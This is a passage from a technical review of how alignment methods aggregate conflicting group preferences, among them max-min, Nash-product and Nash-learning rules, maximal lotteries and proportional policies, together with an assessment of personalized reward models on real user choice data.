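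This experiment provides little evidence about conflicts over a shared answer, because the prompt included the user's group. The model could give Egyptian and Japanese respondents different answers to the same question, so it could improve one country's results without overriding the other's preferences. The training data also marked each country's most popular answer as correct. If 55% of a country's respondents chose one option, the other 45% had no influence on that example.

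Using losses instead of rewards introduces another problem. A group whose members choose the same response 90% of the time has a loss of at least 0.33, while a group split 60:40 has a loss of at least 0.67, even if the model predicts both shares perfectly. Training would keep giving more weight to the divided group even when its loss could not be reduced further. A developer could instead compare each group's loss with its lowest achievable loss, if there were enough data to estimate it.

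Other methods change the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds constraints that equalize how well one reward model predicts different groups' preferences. This doesn't require comparing utilities, but a reward model could satisfy the constraints by becoming less accurate for the majority without becoming more accurate for anyone else.

### Who is worst off?

The max-min rule has a more basic technical problem. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves the Bradley-Terry predictions unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. The table shows the earlier example with a constant added to the minority's values. All three rows fit the comparisons equally well.

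| Added to the minority's values | Minority's values for X, Y, Z | Weighted average picks | Max-min picks | Weighted Nash picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6, 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 5 | 6, 11, 9 | X | Z | X |
| 10 | 11, 16, 14 | X | X | X |

The max-min rule can therefore pick any of the three answers, depending on a constant that the data don't determine. In the last row, the minority always appears better off than the majority, so the training loop would use only the majority's reward, which is the opposite of what it is meant to do. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

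Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the Nash product positive. They note that different constants may lead to different optimal policies, and their guarantees hold only for the constant chosen. Chakraborty and colleagues' training loop compares the learned rewards directly. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the lowest-reward group is the one whose reward implies the most spread-out policy. That group might simply have the mildest preferences.

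Average utility avoids this problem because adding a constant to one group's values shifts every answer's average equally. But its choice depends on the units of each group's values. If we multiply the minority's values by 5, the averages for X, Y and Z become 9.0, 10.8 and 10.4, and Y wins. Multiplying a group's values by a positive number doesn't change the Nash rule's choice, but the rule requires a meaningful zero.

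Philosophers and economists distinguish three kinds of welfare comparison, which *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) calls level, unit and zero comparisons. Level comparisons determine whether one person is better off than another, unit comparisons whether one person gains more than another, and zero comparisons whether a person's welfare is positive or negative. Max-min requires level comparisons, the average requires unit comparisons, and the Nash product requires a zero point for each group.

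Reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry model measure different people's strength of feeling in the same units only if everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given strength of feeling. The model always maps equal gaps to equal choice probabilities, so if one group answers more carelessly than others, it will seem to care less than it does.

### Choosing a common scale

Developers can replace the arbitrary constant with a deliberate choice, for example by measuring how much each group gains over the reference policy. Any constant then cancels, even if it varies between prompts, because it affects both policies equally. Bargaining theory uses a similar starting point. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes an egalitarian rule that measures each party's gain over its disagreement value, which is what it gets if bargaining fails.

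A second option is to measure how far each answer falls short of the group's favorite. A third is to rescale each group's utilities so that its worst answer scores 0 and its best scores 1. The table applies these measures to the example, with a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often. Each cell shows the majority's value, then the minority's.

| Measure | X | Y | Z | Best for the worst-off group |
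|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10, 1 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | Y |
| Gain over the reference policy | 2.0, −2.7 | −2.0, 2.3 | 0, 0.3 | Z |
| Shortfall from the group's favorite | 0, 5 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | Z |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.6 | Z |

The agreement on Z is encouraging, but it depends on the reference policy. If that policy already gave X 90% of the time and Y and Z 5% each, X would produce gains of 0.3 and −0.4, and the max-min rule would pick X over Y and Z. Measuring gains from a biased starting point can therefore preserve the bias.

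Rescaling has a different weakness: adding an answer that nobody would choose can change which answer wins. Suppose we add an answer W that the majority values at 6 and the minority at −100. The minority's rescaled values for X, Y and Z become 0.95, 1 and 0.98, so X now looks nearly as good to the minority as Y, and the max-min rule switches from Z to X. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives the main reason for rescaling anyway, which is that it stops people from dominating the total by reporting extremely high utilities.

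Some methods score every group on the same bounded scale. *APPA* (2026), for example, gives each group a score between 0 and 1 on every test question and reports the average and the lowest group's score. This makes the comparison explicit, but a score of 0.7 may mean something different to each group. Anchor labels such as "acceptable" would supply a zero point, although groups may interpret the word differently.

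Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, judge how well a policy serves each group against what is possible for that group. Their algorithm is given each user's groups, which can overlap, and needs only one comparison from each training user. Its main guarantee is that, with enough data, no fixed distribution over answers would beat the policy by more than a small margin in any group's own comparisons. This guarantee doesn't refer to utility, so there is no constant to choose.

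They also prove a guarantee about welfare, which requires stronger assumptions. Utilities must lie between 0 and 1, and everyone must choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with the same sharpness $s$, the number that multiplies each utility gap. Define a group's distortion as the welfare it would get from its best fixed distribution of answers, divided by the welfare it actually gets. With unlimited data, distortion is at most

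$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{s}+1}{e^{s}-1},$$

which is 1.08 at $s=1$ and 2.5 at $s=5$. The bound gets worse as choices become more consistent because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better bound in the worst case.

In a test on human ratings of four coffees, a method that can serve different coffees to different groups gave the worst-served group about 93% of the welfare available to it (an average distortion of 1.08). The figure was about 78% (a distortion of 1.28) for Nash learning, which has no single reward function and gives everyone the same distribution of answers. Much of the improvement presumably comes from being able to treat groups differently. When everyone has to share one answer, a guarantee this strong for every group may be impossible.

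### Small groups, strong feelings and harmful views

Even a perfect common scale would not settle the moral dispute. In the original example, if Y is chosen over X, each member of the majority loses 4 points and each member of the minority gains 5. With 80 people in the majority and 20 in the minority, the majority loses 320 points in total and the minority gains 100. The max-min rule would still choose Y if the minority were one person in a million.

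*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that no group should be systematically disadvantaged by how developers construct the training objective. This is a good reason to check how each group fares, especially when the same people would otherwise lose on prompt after prompt. It is a weaker argument for max-min, because the majority could complain that its own wishes stop counting whenever another group is worse off.

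The Nash rule falls in between. In the example, it picks X if the smaller group is under about 14% of the population, Z up to about 41%, and Y above that. The average picks X until the smaller group reaches 40%. A developer can also apply any of these rules to each group's average over all prompts, as Chakraborty and colleagues do, rather than prompt by prompt. The minority might then get its way on the topics it cares about most and give way on others.

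The result also depends on who counts as a group. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight, whatever its size. With the majority and minority as two equal parties, the average values of X, Y and Z are 5.5, 6 and 6. If the majority counts as two parties, the averages become 7, 6 and 6.7, and X wins. Under max-min, splitting groups more finely doesn't increase the majority's influence, but it means more small groups could be the worst off.

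Max-min depends on how badly off people are, while the average depends on how much they stand to gain or lose. Suppose the 20% group dislikes every option and values X, Y and Z at −100, −98 and −99. Max-min picks Y because this group is so badly off, even though Y is only slightly better for them. The average still picks X because the group would gain little from a change. If the group instead valued X at −100 and Y at 0, Y would also have a higher average than X.

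Both give people a reason to exaggerate. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which found that methods like Zhong's may not reward honest answers. Rescaling everyone's utilities would limit exaggeration but also hide real differences in need. In the college-application example, it would treat a student who depends on grant money the same as one who finds the information mildly distracting.

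Harmful views are the hardest case for rules that protect minorities. If 5% of users want answers that demean an ethnic group, max-min could give them great influence, because a model that refuses leaves them worse off than anyone else. A proportional lottery would produce the answers they want 5% of the time. Averaging preferences would usually prevent such answers, but it would not protect the ethnic group if most users wanted them.

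Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude some answers as unreasonable and some perspectives as off limits, but acknowledge that these decisions may be subjective or arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues assume that someone outside the algorithm has already decided which preferences are admissible. A developer might try to count only what people want for themselves. This would exclude the wish to see other people demeaned, but it would also exclude many ordinary political preferences, such as wanting car-free streets for the sake of one's neighbors' health.

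*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that project managers and clients often choose which values to prioritize, while annotators only apply the labels.

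## Can alignment do without a single reward function?

Welfare rules such as max-min need a reward function for each group and a common scale for comparing them. Some researchers avoid both requirements by working directly with the share of people who prefer one response to another. These shares can also describe group preferences that no reward function can express.

### Majorities can go in circles

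Suppose one third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. The first and last groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Each person's preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when we pool them.

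A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts that people split evenly on every pair, although they actually split 67% to 33%. A small change in group sizes breaks the tie. If the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of the population, A scores about 0.013 higher than B, and B scores higher than C by the same amount. At $\beta=0.01$, with a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, the trained policy produces A 75% of the time and C 5% of the time, even though 66% of people prefer C to A.

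It is hard to say how often cycles matter in practice. The earlier result that a cycle becomes almost certain holds only when there are enough responses. In one case of the proof in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the bound guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only with about 6,400 responses. The true chance may be much higher, but three people ranking three responses at random produce a cycle only 5.6% of the time. Cycles also require people to disagree in more than one way. If people differ only in their ideal length, and each prefers the response closest to her ideal, the response closest to the median person's ideal beats every other.

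### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model. The model takes a prompt and two responses, and outputs the probability $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. It can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't have to derive this probability from a separate score for each response.

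A preference model can't say how good a response is on its own, so training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. We can think of this as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching policies.

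In the cycle, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time can't be exploited this way. Against the policy that always gives A, for example, it ties when it gives A, wins a third of the time when it gives B, and wins two thirds of the time when it gives C, so it averages 50%.

Munos and colleagues argue that this solution is also more stable than RLHF's. With groups of 34%, 33% and 33%, the Nash policy gives A and C each 34% of the time and B 32%. RLHF without a penalty would always give A, and a tiny change in the group sizes could make it always give another response.

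The choice of comparisons should also matter less, because a perfect preference model gives the same answer for a pair no matter how developers chose which pairs to compare. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only approximately when data is limited.

### Training against an opponent

In practice, Nash learning applies a KL penalty with weight $\tau$ to both players. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favors better responses without always giving the best one.

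Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward because the opponent changes during training. A policy that only learns to beat its current self might cycle from A to C to B and back to A. The average of the past policies can still approach the equilibrium, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of space.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training against a blend of the current and reference policies:

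$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ shrinks during training. Each update raises the probability of responses that do well against the blend. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself converges, with a KL divergence from the equilibrium of at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates at $\tau=0.1$ and about 800,000 at $\tau=0.01$. The proof assumes exact updates to every response's probability, so it doesn't cover a neural network.

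Munos and colleagues tested a neural-network version of Nash learning on summarizing Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Its mixing weight ranges from 0, where the policy trains against itself, to 1, where it trains against the fixed reference policy. At a weight of 0.125, the judge preferred the policy's summaries to those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% at a weight of 0 and 14.8% at a weight of 1. Munos and colleagues say that these tests don't show one method to be superior, partly because Nash learning and RLHF used different learned models. Comparisons by a single AI judge also can't measure how well a method serves people who disagree.

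### A voting rule with a lottery

The solution to the game without a penalty is a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning and its variants approximate this rule.

If one response beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery always selects it. In the earlier example where 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, it selects A, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first. Near-duplicates also distort the result less than they do under the Borda count. If we add an exact paraphrase of A to the three-way cycle, the two versions split A's one-third probability, and the other two responses keep one third each.

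The probabilities in a maximal lottery can differ from the shares of people who like each option best. Suppose A beats B with 55% of votes, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 70%. These results can occur when 30% of people like A best, 35% like B best and 35% like C best. The maximal lottery picks A 29% of the time, B 57% and C 14%. It picks B four times as often as C, although the two are equally popular as first choices.

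This happens because, in a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A response can therefore become less likely to be selected when it becomes more popular. If another 10% of people come to prefer A to B, and nothing else changes, A's probability falls from 29% to 22%. A's larger margin over B makes the lottery select C more often, and C beats A.

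### A bare majority takes everything

Without a regularization penalty, Nash learning mixes responses only when no response beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the policy always gives that response. If the same 49% are outvoted on every prompt, they never get the response they prefer.

The KL penalty softens this result, as it does in RLHF. For two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, the Nash policy's odds of giving the majority's choice are $\exp((p-\tfrac12)/\tau)$, where $p$ is the majority's share. With a 60:40 split and $\tau=0.1$, it gives that choice 73% of the time, compared with 98.3% for RLHF at $\beta=0.1$. But $\tau$ and $\beta$ are on different scales, and at $\tau=0.025$ Nash learning also gives the majority's choice about 98% of the time. Weakening the penalty can therefore make Nash learning favor the majority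 as strongly as RLHF does.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

Always following the majority can reduce average welfare when a minority cares more about the outcome. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, the ratio of achievable to actual welfare. Brodkey and colleagues use the same ratio for groups, but Gölz and colleagues apply it to the whole population's average utility and take the worst case over all populations, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means a method can lose up to half the achievable average utility.

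They make the same assumptions about utilities and choices that Brodkey and colleagues later adopted, with $s$ again the sharpness of people's choices. They consider one prompt at a time and let the policy take any form. Under these assumptions, Nash learning's distortion has the same upper bound, $d(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{s}+1}{e^{s}-1}$. If someone would choose her least favorite response over her favorite 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and $d(s)$ is 2.34, so Nash learning would achieve at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

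The proof starts from the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ satisfies

$$P(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\; s\,\big(L\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(s)-\frac12}{s},$$

where $U$ is average utility. If $x$ comes from the Nash policy and $y$ from the best one, the left side averages at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell$ times the Nash policy's, and $L/\ell$ equals $d(s)$.

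No method can guarantee less distortion when each person provides only one comparison. Suppose $s=4.6$ and there are many responses. About 19% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Comparisons between any two responses then split 50:50, so no method can tell from the data which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of each other response is 0.08. With several comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any rule that is unlikely to choose a response that loses to every other response by majority vote, including Nash learning and RLHF.

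RLHF has weaker guarantees, and DPO has the same ones because the two are equivalent in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $d(s)$, or about $s/2$ for large $s$ | Also $d(s)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $s$ for large $s$, and at most $d(s)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |

At $s=4.6$, the upper bound without a KL limit guarantees RLHF only 18% of the best average utility. With a KL limit, RLHF can do far worse. For example, suppose $s=10$ and 99.9% of people value responses A, B and C at 0.1, 0 and 1, respectively. The other 0.1% value only B, at 1. If C appears in the comparison data 2,000 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend mostly on how often they beat C. B beats C 0.10% of the time and A only 0.06%, so B scores higher than A.

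C is the best response, so this would do no harm if the policy could produce C. But if the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit can leave only A and B as options. RLHF then moves toward B, although A's average utility is 100 times higher. Nash learning compares A with B directly and moves toward A, which 73% of people prefer.

This example depends on comparison data that differs greatly from what the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, which is closer to collecting comparisons between a model's own responses. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if developers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way.

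Low distortion does not protect minorities. In the college-application example, if we scale the largest gap to 1 and give each person's less preferred response a utility of 0, including the grant information gives an average utility of 0.20 and leaving it out gives 0.08. Without a penalty, Nash learning leaves it out because the majority prefers that. This loses 60% of the achievable utility, which is within the 80% loss that the bound allows at $s=10$. The ratio of these utilities also depends on where we set zero, which comparisons can't determine.

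Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on coffee ratings from 3,369 people. Compared with choosing a coffee at random, it raised average welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random choice. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Random choice did worse in that test, at 1.74 compared with 1.36 for Nash learning, partly because two of the answers were false.

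### Sharing probability in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim to give each response about as often as people like it best. They define a group as everyone with the same favorite response. As we saw with calibrated ensembles, comparisons don't reveal the size of these groups, but they do limit it. Everyone whose favorite is A prefers A to any other response, so if only 30% of people prefer A to C, at most 30% can like A best. For response $y_i$, the limit is its lowest share against any rival:

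$$u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(y_i\succ y_j),\qquad \pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The policy gives each response with probability proportional to its limit. The table compares this policy with RLHF and Nash learning, both without a penalty, for populations from the examples above and earlier sections. The percentages are for responses A, B and, where there is a third, C.

| Population | Favorite responses | RLHF | Nash learning | Proportional method |
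|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% prefer A to B | 51, 49 | A | A | 51, 49 |
| 60% rank A, B, C; 40% rank B, C, A | 60, 40, 0 | B | A | 60, 40, 0 |
| Uneven cycle | 30, 35, 35 | C | 29, 57, 14 | 26, 39, 35 |
| Half rank A, B, C; half rank C, B, A | 50, 0, 50 | Tie | Any mixture | 33, 33, 33 |

The last row shows the method's main limitation. Preferences split evenly on every pair, so all three limits are 50%, and the policy outputs B a third of the time even though it is nobody's first choice.

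The method satisfies four axioms. Monotonicity requires that moving a response up in people's rankings never makes it less likely, and Pareto efficiency requires the policy to favor a response that everyone prefers. Kim and colleagues add population-proportional alignment, which requires each group's favorite to get a probability of at least $\alpha$ times the group's share, where $\alpha$ is positive but can depend on the population. In the last row of the table, $\alpha$ is two thirds. The fourth axiom limits what a group can gain by misreporting. Under this method, a group with share $w$ can't raise its favorite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, so a 20% group could never raise it above 60%. Neither RLHF nor Nash learning satisfies the last two axioms.

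The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee an $\alpha$ above $2/M$ for every population. With ten responses, such a method can guarantee a group at most 20% of its share.

Near-duplicates also distort the formula's results. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the policy gives A 60% of the time. If we add three paraphrases of A that people like as much as A, each version of A has a limit of 50% and B has a limit of 40%. The policy then gives some version of A 83% of the time. A developer would need to group similar responses first, whereas a maximal lottery handles exact duplicates without this step.

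### Proportionality against majority rule

A method that always picks the majority winner gives every other group's favorite zero probability, so no method can satisfy both proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency. Kim and colleagues compromise by making the policy proportional to $u_i e^{b u_i}$. At $b=0$ this is the proportional method, and as $b$ grows it approaches a rule that always picks the majority winner when there is one. With a 60:40 split and $b=10$, the policy picks the majority's choice 92% of the time.

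They tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They sampled 100,000 comparisons and measured how often people preferred each policy's recommendation to a random movie.

| Method | Win rate against a random movie | Lowest ratio of a movie's probability to its share of fans |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method, $b=0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 |

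The proportional method gave every movie's fans at least about half their share, but most people would find its recommendations only slightly better than random ones. That is a serious drawback if people mostly agree about which movies are worth watching. Part of the gap arises because win rates are higher for broadly popular movies, so a policy that recommends niche favorites will usually score lower.

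Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In one test, 1,000 simulated people had preferences among ten colors. The proportional method's win rate against the original model was 61.6%, compared with 85.7% for DPO. The worst-served group got only 9% of its share under the proportional method and practically nothing under DPO. In another test, the model followed ordinary instructions and GPT-4.1 simulated preferences for different styles. The worst-served group got 50% of its share under the proportional method and 38% under DPO, and the proportional method's win rate was less than one point lower. For preferences about expertise, the worst-served group's figures were 14% and 13%. Kim and colleagues suspect that errors in GPT-4.1's classification of the responses hid some of the differences.

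### Cost and scale

Nash learning needs a second response for every comparison during training, whereas a reward model can score a single response. Nash-MD also has to sample from a blend of two policies, but it doesn't have to store all the earlier policies. Kim and colleagues estimate that their method takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO, because it trains one network to estimate the limits $u_i$ and another to act on them.

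The tests are small compared with deployed systems. Munos and colleagues trained on a single summarization task and wrote that a proper comparison with RLHF would need a larger evaluation. Kim and colleagues used a small model and simulated preferences for their language tests. Brodkey and colleagues' experiments, published in October 2026, involve choosing among four coffees or six fixed answers and do not train a language model. None of the three papers tests whether a large chat model trained without a reward function serves disagreeing users better than one trained with RLHF.

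## How well do these methods work for real people?

Personal and group-specific reward models made their largest gains in tests with simulated users, whose differences researchers had written into the data. Three studies compared several of these methods with a Bradley-Terry model on real people's choices. The choices came from PRISM, judgments of Reddit summaries, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and pick the better of two answers, each from an unnamed language model.

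### Gains over one shared reward model

Each of the three studies also introduced its own method. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) proposed variational reward factorization (VRF). Like LoRe, VRF gives each user weights on shared reward functions, but its predictions are closer to 50% when the user's heavily weighted functions disagree. For example, suppose a user gives equal weight to two functions, and one scores a response 3 points above the alternative while the other scores it 1 point below. The average gap is 1 point, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a 73% chance that she will choose the response, while VRF predicts 65%.

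*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from LoRe's design and adds a large pool of responses that nobody had judged. It predicts whether each user would like a response, keeps the most confident predictions and trains on them as if the user had made those judgments. This requires scores that mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, which comparisons alone don't provide. PerSPL therefore pushes the average score of each compared pair toward zero. If one pair scores 101 and 100 and another scores 1 and 0, perfect centering would turn both into 0.5 and −0.5.

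*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) added a written description of the user and some of that user's past choices to the input of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

The table shows how often each reward model predicted the choices of people the researchers set aside for testing. The figures for Ryan and colleagues come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

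| Study | Data | Bradley-Terry | VPL | PAL | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 60.2% | 58.8% | 60.8% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 60.4% | 56.7% | 60.6% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 65.2% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 67.7% | 70.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 78.1% | 61.9% | 58.4% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
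| Ryan and colleagues | PRISM | 64.3% | 58.2% | 54.2% | – | 62.7% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | 68.3% | 54.9% | 56.7% | – | 69.7% |

The new methods beat the Bradley-Terry model in five of the six rows, by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. The older methods did worse. VPL lost to the Bradley-Terry model in every row, PAL never led it by a full point, and LoRe's largest lead was 2.5 points.

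Some of the low scores reflect unequal conditions. Xu and colleagues ran VPL and PAL on the small language models that came with their published code, while the other methods used features from a much larger one. Ryan and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry model on more data than the personal methods, because it didn't need several comparisons from each person. This made the test less fair to the personal methods, but the ability to learn from someone who made only one comparison is also a practical advantage of a shared reward model.

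Lee and colleagues trained all the reward models from the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, so theirs is the most even comparison. It casts doubt on LoRe's strongest earlier result, a ten-point lead over a Bradley-Terry model in Bose and colleagues' own test on PRISM. In the new test, the Bradley-Terry model did about as well as it had in the earlier one, but LoRe fell slightly behind it. The difference could come from the language model or from the choice of participants, since Bose and colleagues had left out people with few conversations.

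PerSPL had the largest gains, but it also used the extra pool of unjudged responses. LoRe has the same reward architecture but didn't use that pool, and it beat the Bradley-Terry model by only 0.3 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 2.9 for PerSPL. Xu and colleagues didn't test existing methods that train one shared reward model on unjudged responses, so their results don't show how much of PerSPL's gain depended on personalization.

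### How certain are the gains?

Lee and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each repeated their tests with five random seeds. On PRISM, accuracy typically varied by less than one point between runs. On Chatbot Arena, the standard deviations were 3.0 points for the Bradley-Terry model and 2.4 for PerSPL, about as large as the difference in accuracy between the two models. These figures mostly measure chance variation from training and splitting the data, so they don't show whether the results would hold for another group of people. Each Chatbot Arena run used only 571 test comparisons, and that sample size alone gives a run's accuracy a standard error of about 1.7 points.

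Ryan and colleagues added user descriptions to fine-tuned reward models of three sizes and tested them on data from 378 PRISM participants and 89 Chatbot Arena users. The descriptions helped in three of the six combinations of model size and dataset, by 1.4 points at most. Every improvement was within the margin of error, as the 95% confidence intervals were about ±1.7 points for PRISM and ±5.5 points for Chatbot Arena.

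The same methods look better on simulated users. On the most diverse simulated population in PersonalLLM, VRF raised accuracy for new users from 90.5% to 95.1%, a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 1.4 for the real users in PRISM. Simulated users consistently follow a formula, while real users make mistakes, change their minds and supply few comparisons. Randomness in their answers limits how accurate any model can be, so a small gain doesn't prove that people's tastes are nearly the same.

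There is some evidence, though, that people's preferences overlap a good deal. Ryan and colleagues tried to select the comparisons where taste should matter most, keeping only prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalization and pairs of responses on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. A single reward model still predicted 64% of the PRISM choices and 68% of the Chatbot Arena choices, so people evidently had preferences in common even on these pairs.

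Accuracy also ignores how confident a prediction is. VRF's advantage was clearer in average loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. On PRISM, the Bradley-Terry model's loss was 0.686, hardly any better, and VRF's was 0.635. On the Reddit summaries, with 100 training comparisons per user, the Bradley-Terry model picked the right response about 59% of the time, but it was so overconfident that its loss was 0.757, worse than always predicting 50%. Overconfidence matters because policy training amplifies the gaps between scores. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by a constant might correct much of this without any information about individual users, but Lee and colleagues compared VRF only with the uncorrected model.

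All of these figures come from people's choices between existing responses. They measure how well a reward model predicts those choices, and a chatbot trained with a slightly better reward model may or may not please its users more.

### Is it enough to tell the model about the user?

A much simpler approach is to give a capable language model some information about a person and ask which response she would prefer. This needs no special reward model, and a developer can switch to a better language model whenever one becomes available.

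Ryan and colleagues tested several kinds of information. One prompt listed the user's demographic details, which PRISM records. Another contained a running list of facts about her from earlier conversations, in imitation of ChatGPT's memory feature. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, builds a prompt from her past choices in three steps:

1. A language model predicts some of the user's past choices and explains each prediction. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction, repeats this on ten random subsets, and keeps the set of explanations that best helps to predict her other choices.
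2. The language model turns these explanations into a short description of the user, called a persona.
3. The method searches in the same way for the past choices that are most informative as examples.

The table compares these prompts with trained reward models. For SynthesizeMe, it shows the most accurate of several versions in each column, which slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
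|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without user information | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Prompt with demographic details | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Prompt with remembered facts | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| SynthesizeMe prompt, best version | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| VPL | 54.9% | – | 58.2% | – |
| PAL | 56.7% | – | 54.2% | – |
| Bradley-Terry model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

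Prompting beat personal reward models in some of these tests and lost in others. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the best prompt beat VPL and PAL by about five points or more on Chatbot Arena, but VPL beat the prompt by three points on PRISM. With a 3-billion-parameter model, both VPL and PAL beat every prompt on both datasets. Personal reward models therefore seem most useful when the language model is too small to draw conclusions from a description. But the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which used no information about individual users, beat all of these methods, so thousands of other people's choices were more informative than a few of the user's own.

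A person's past choices were more useful than their demographic details, which raised the smallest model's accuracy on PRISM by 3.3 points but slightly lowered the largest model's. Past choices also seem to have mattered more than the personas written from them. With the largest model, a persona alone did worse than no information, and past choices alone did as well as or better than past choices and a persona together. On Chatbot Arena, that model's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice, up to 15, the most that Ryan and colleagues tested.

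The personas may have been too general to help. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched the participant's statement. With the largest model, GPT-4o-mini judged 56% of personas a strong match for the right person and 46–47% a strong match for a randomly chosen one.

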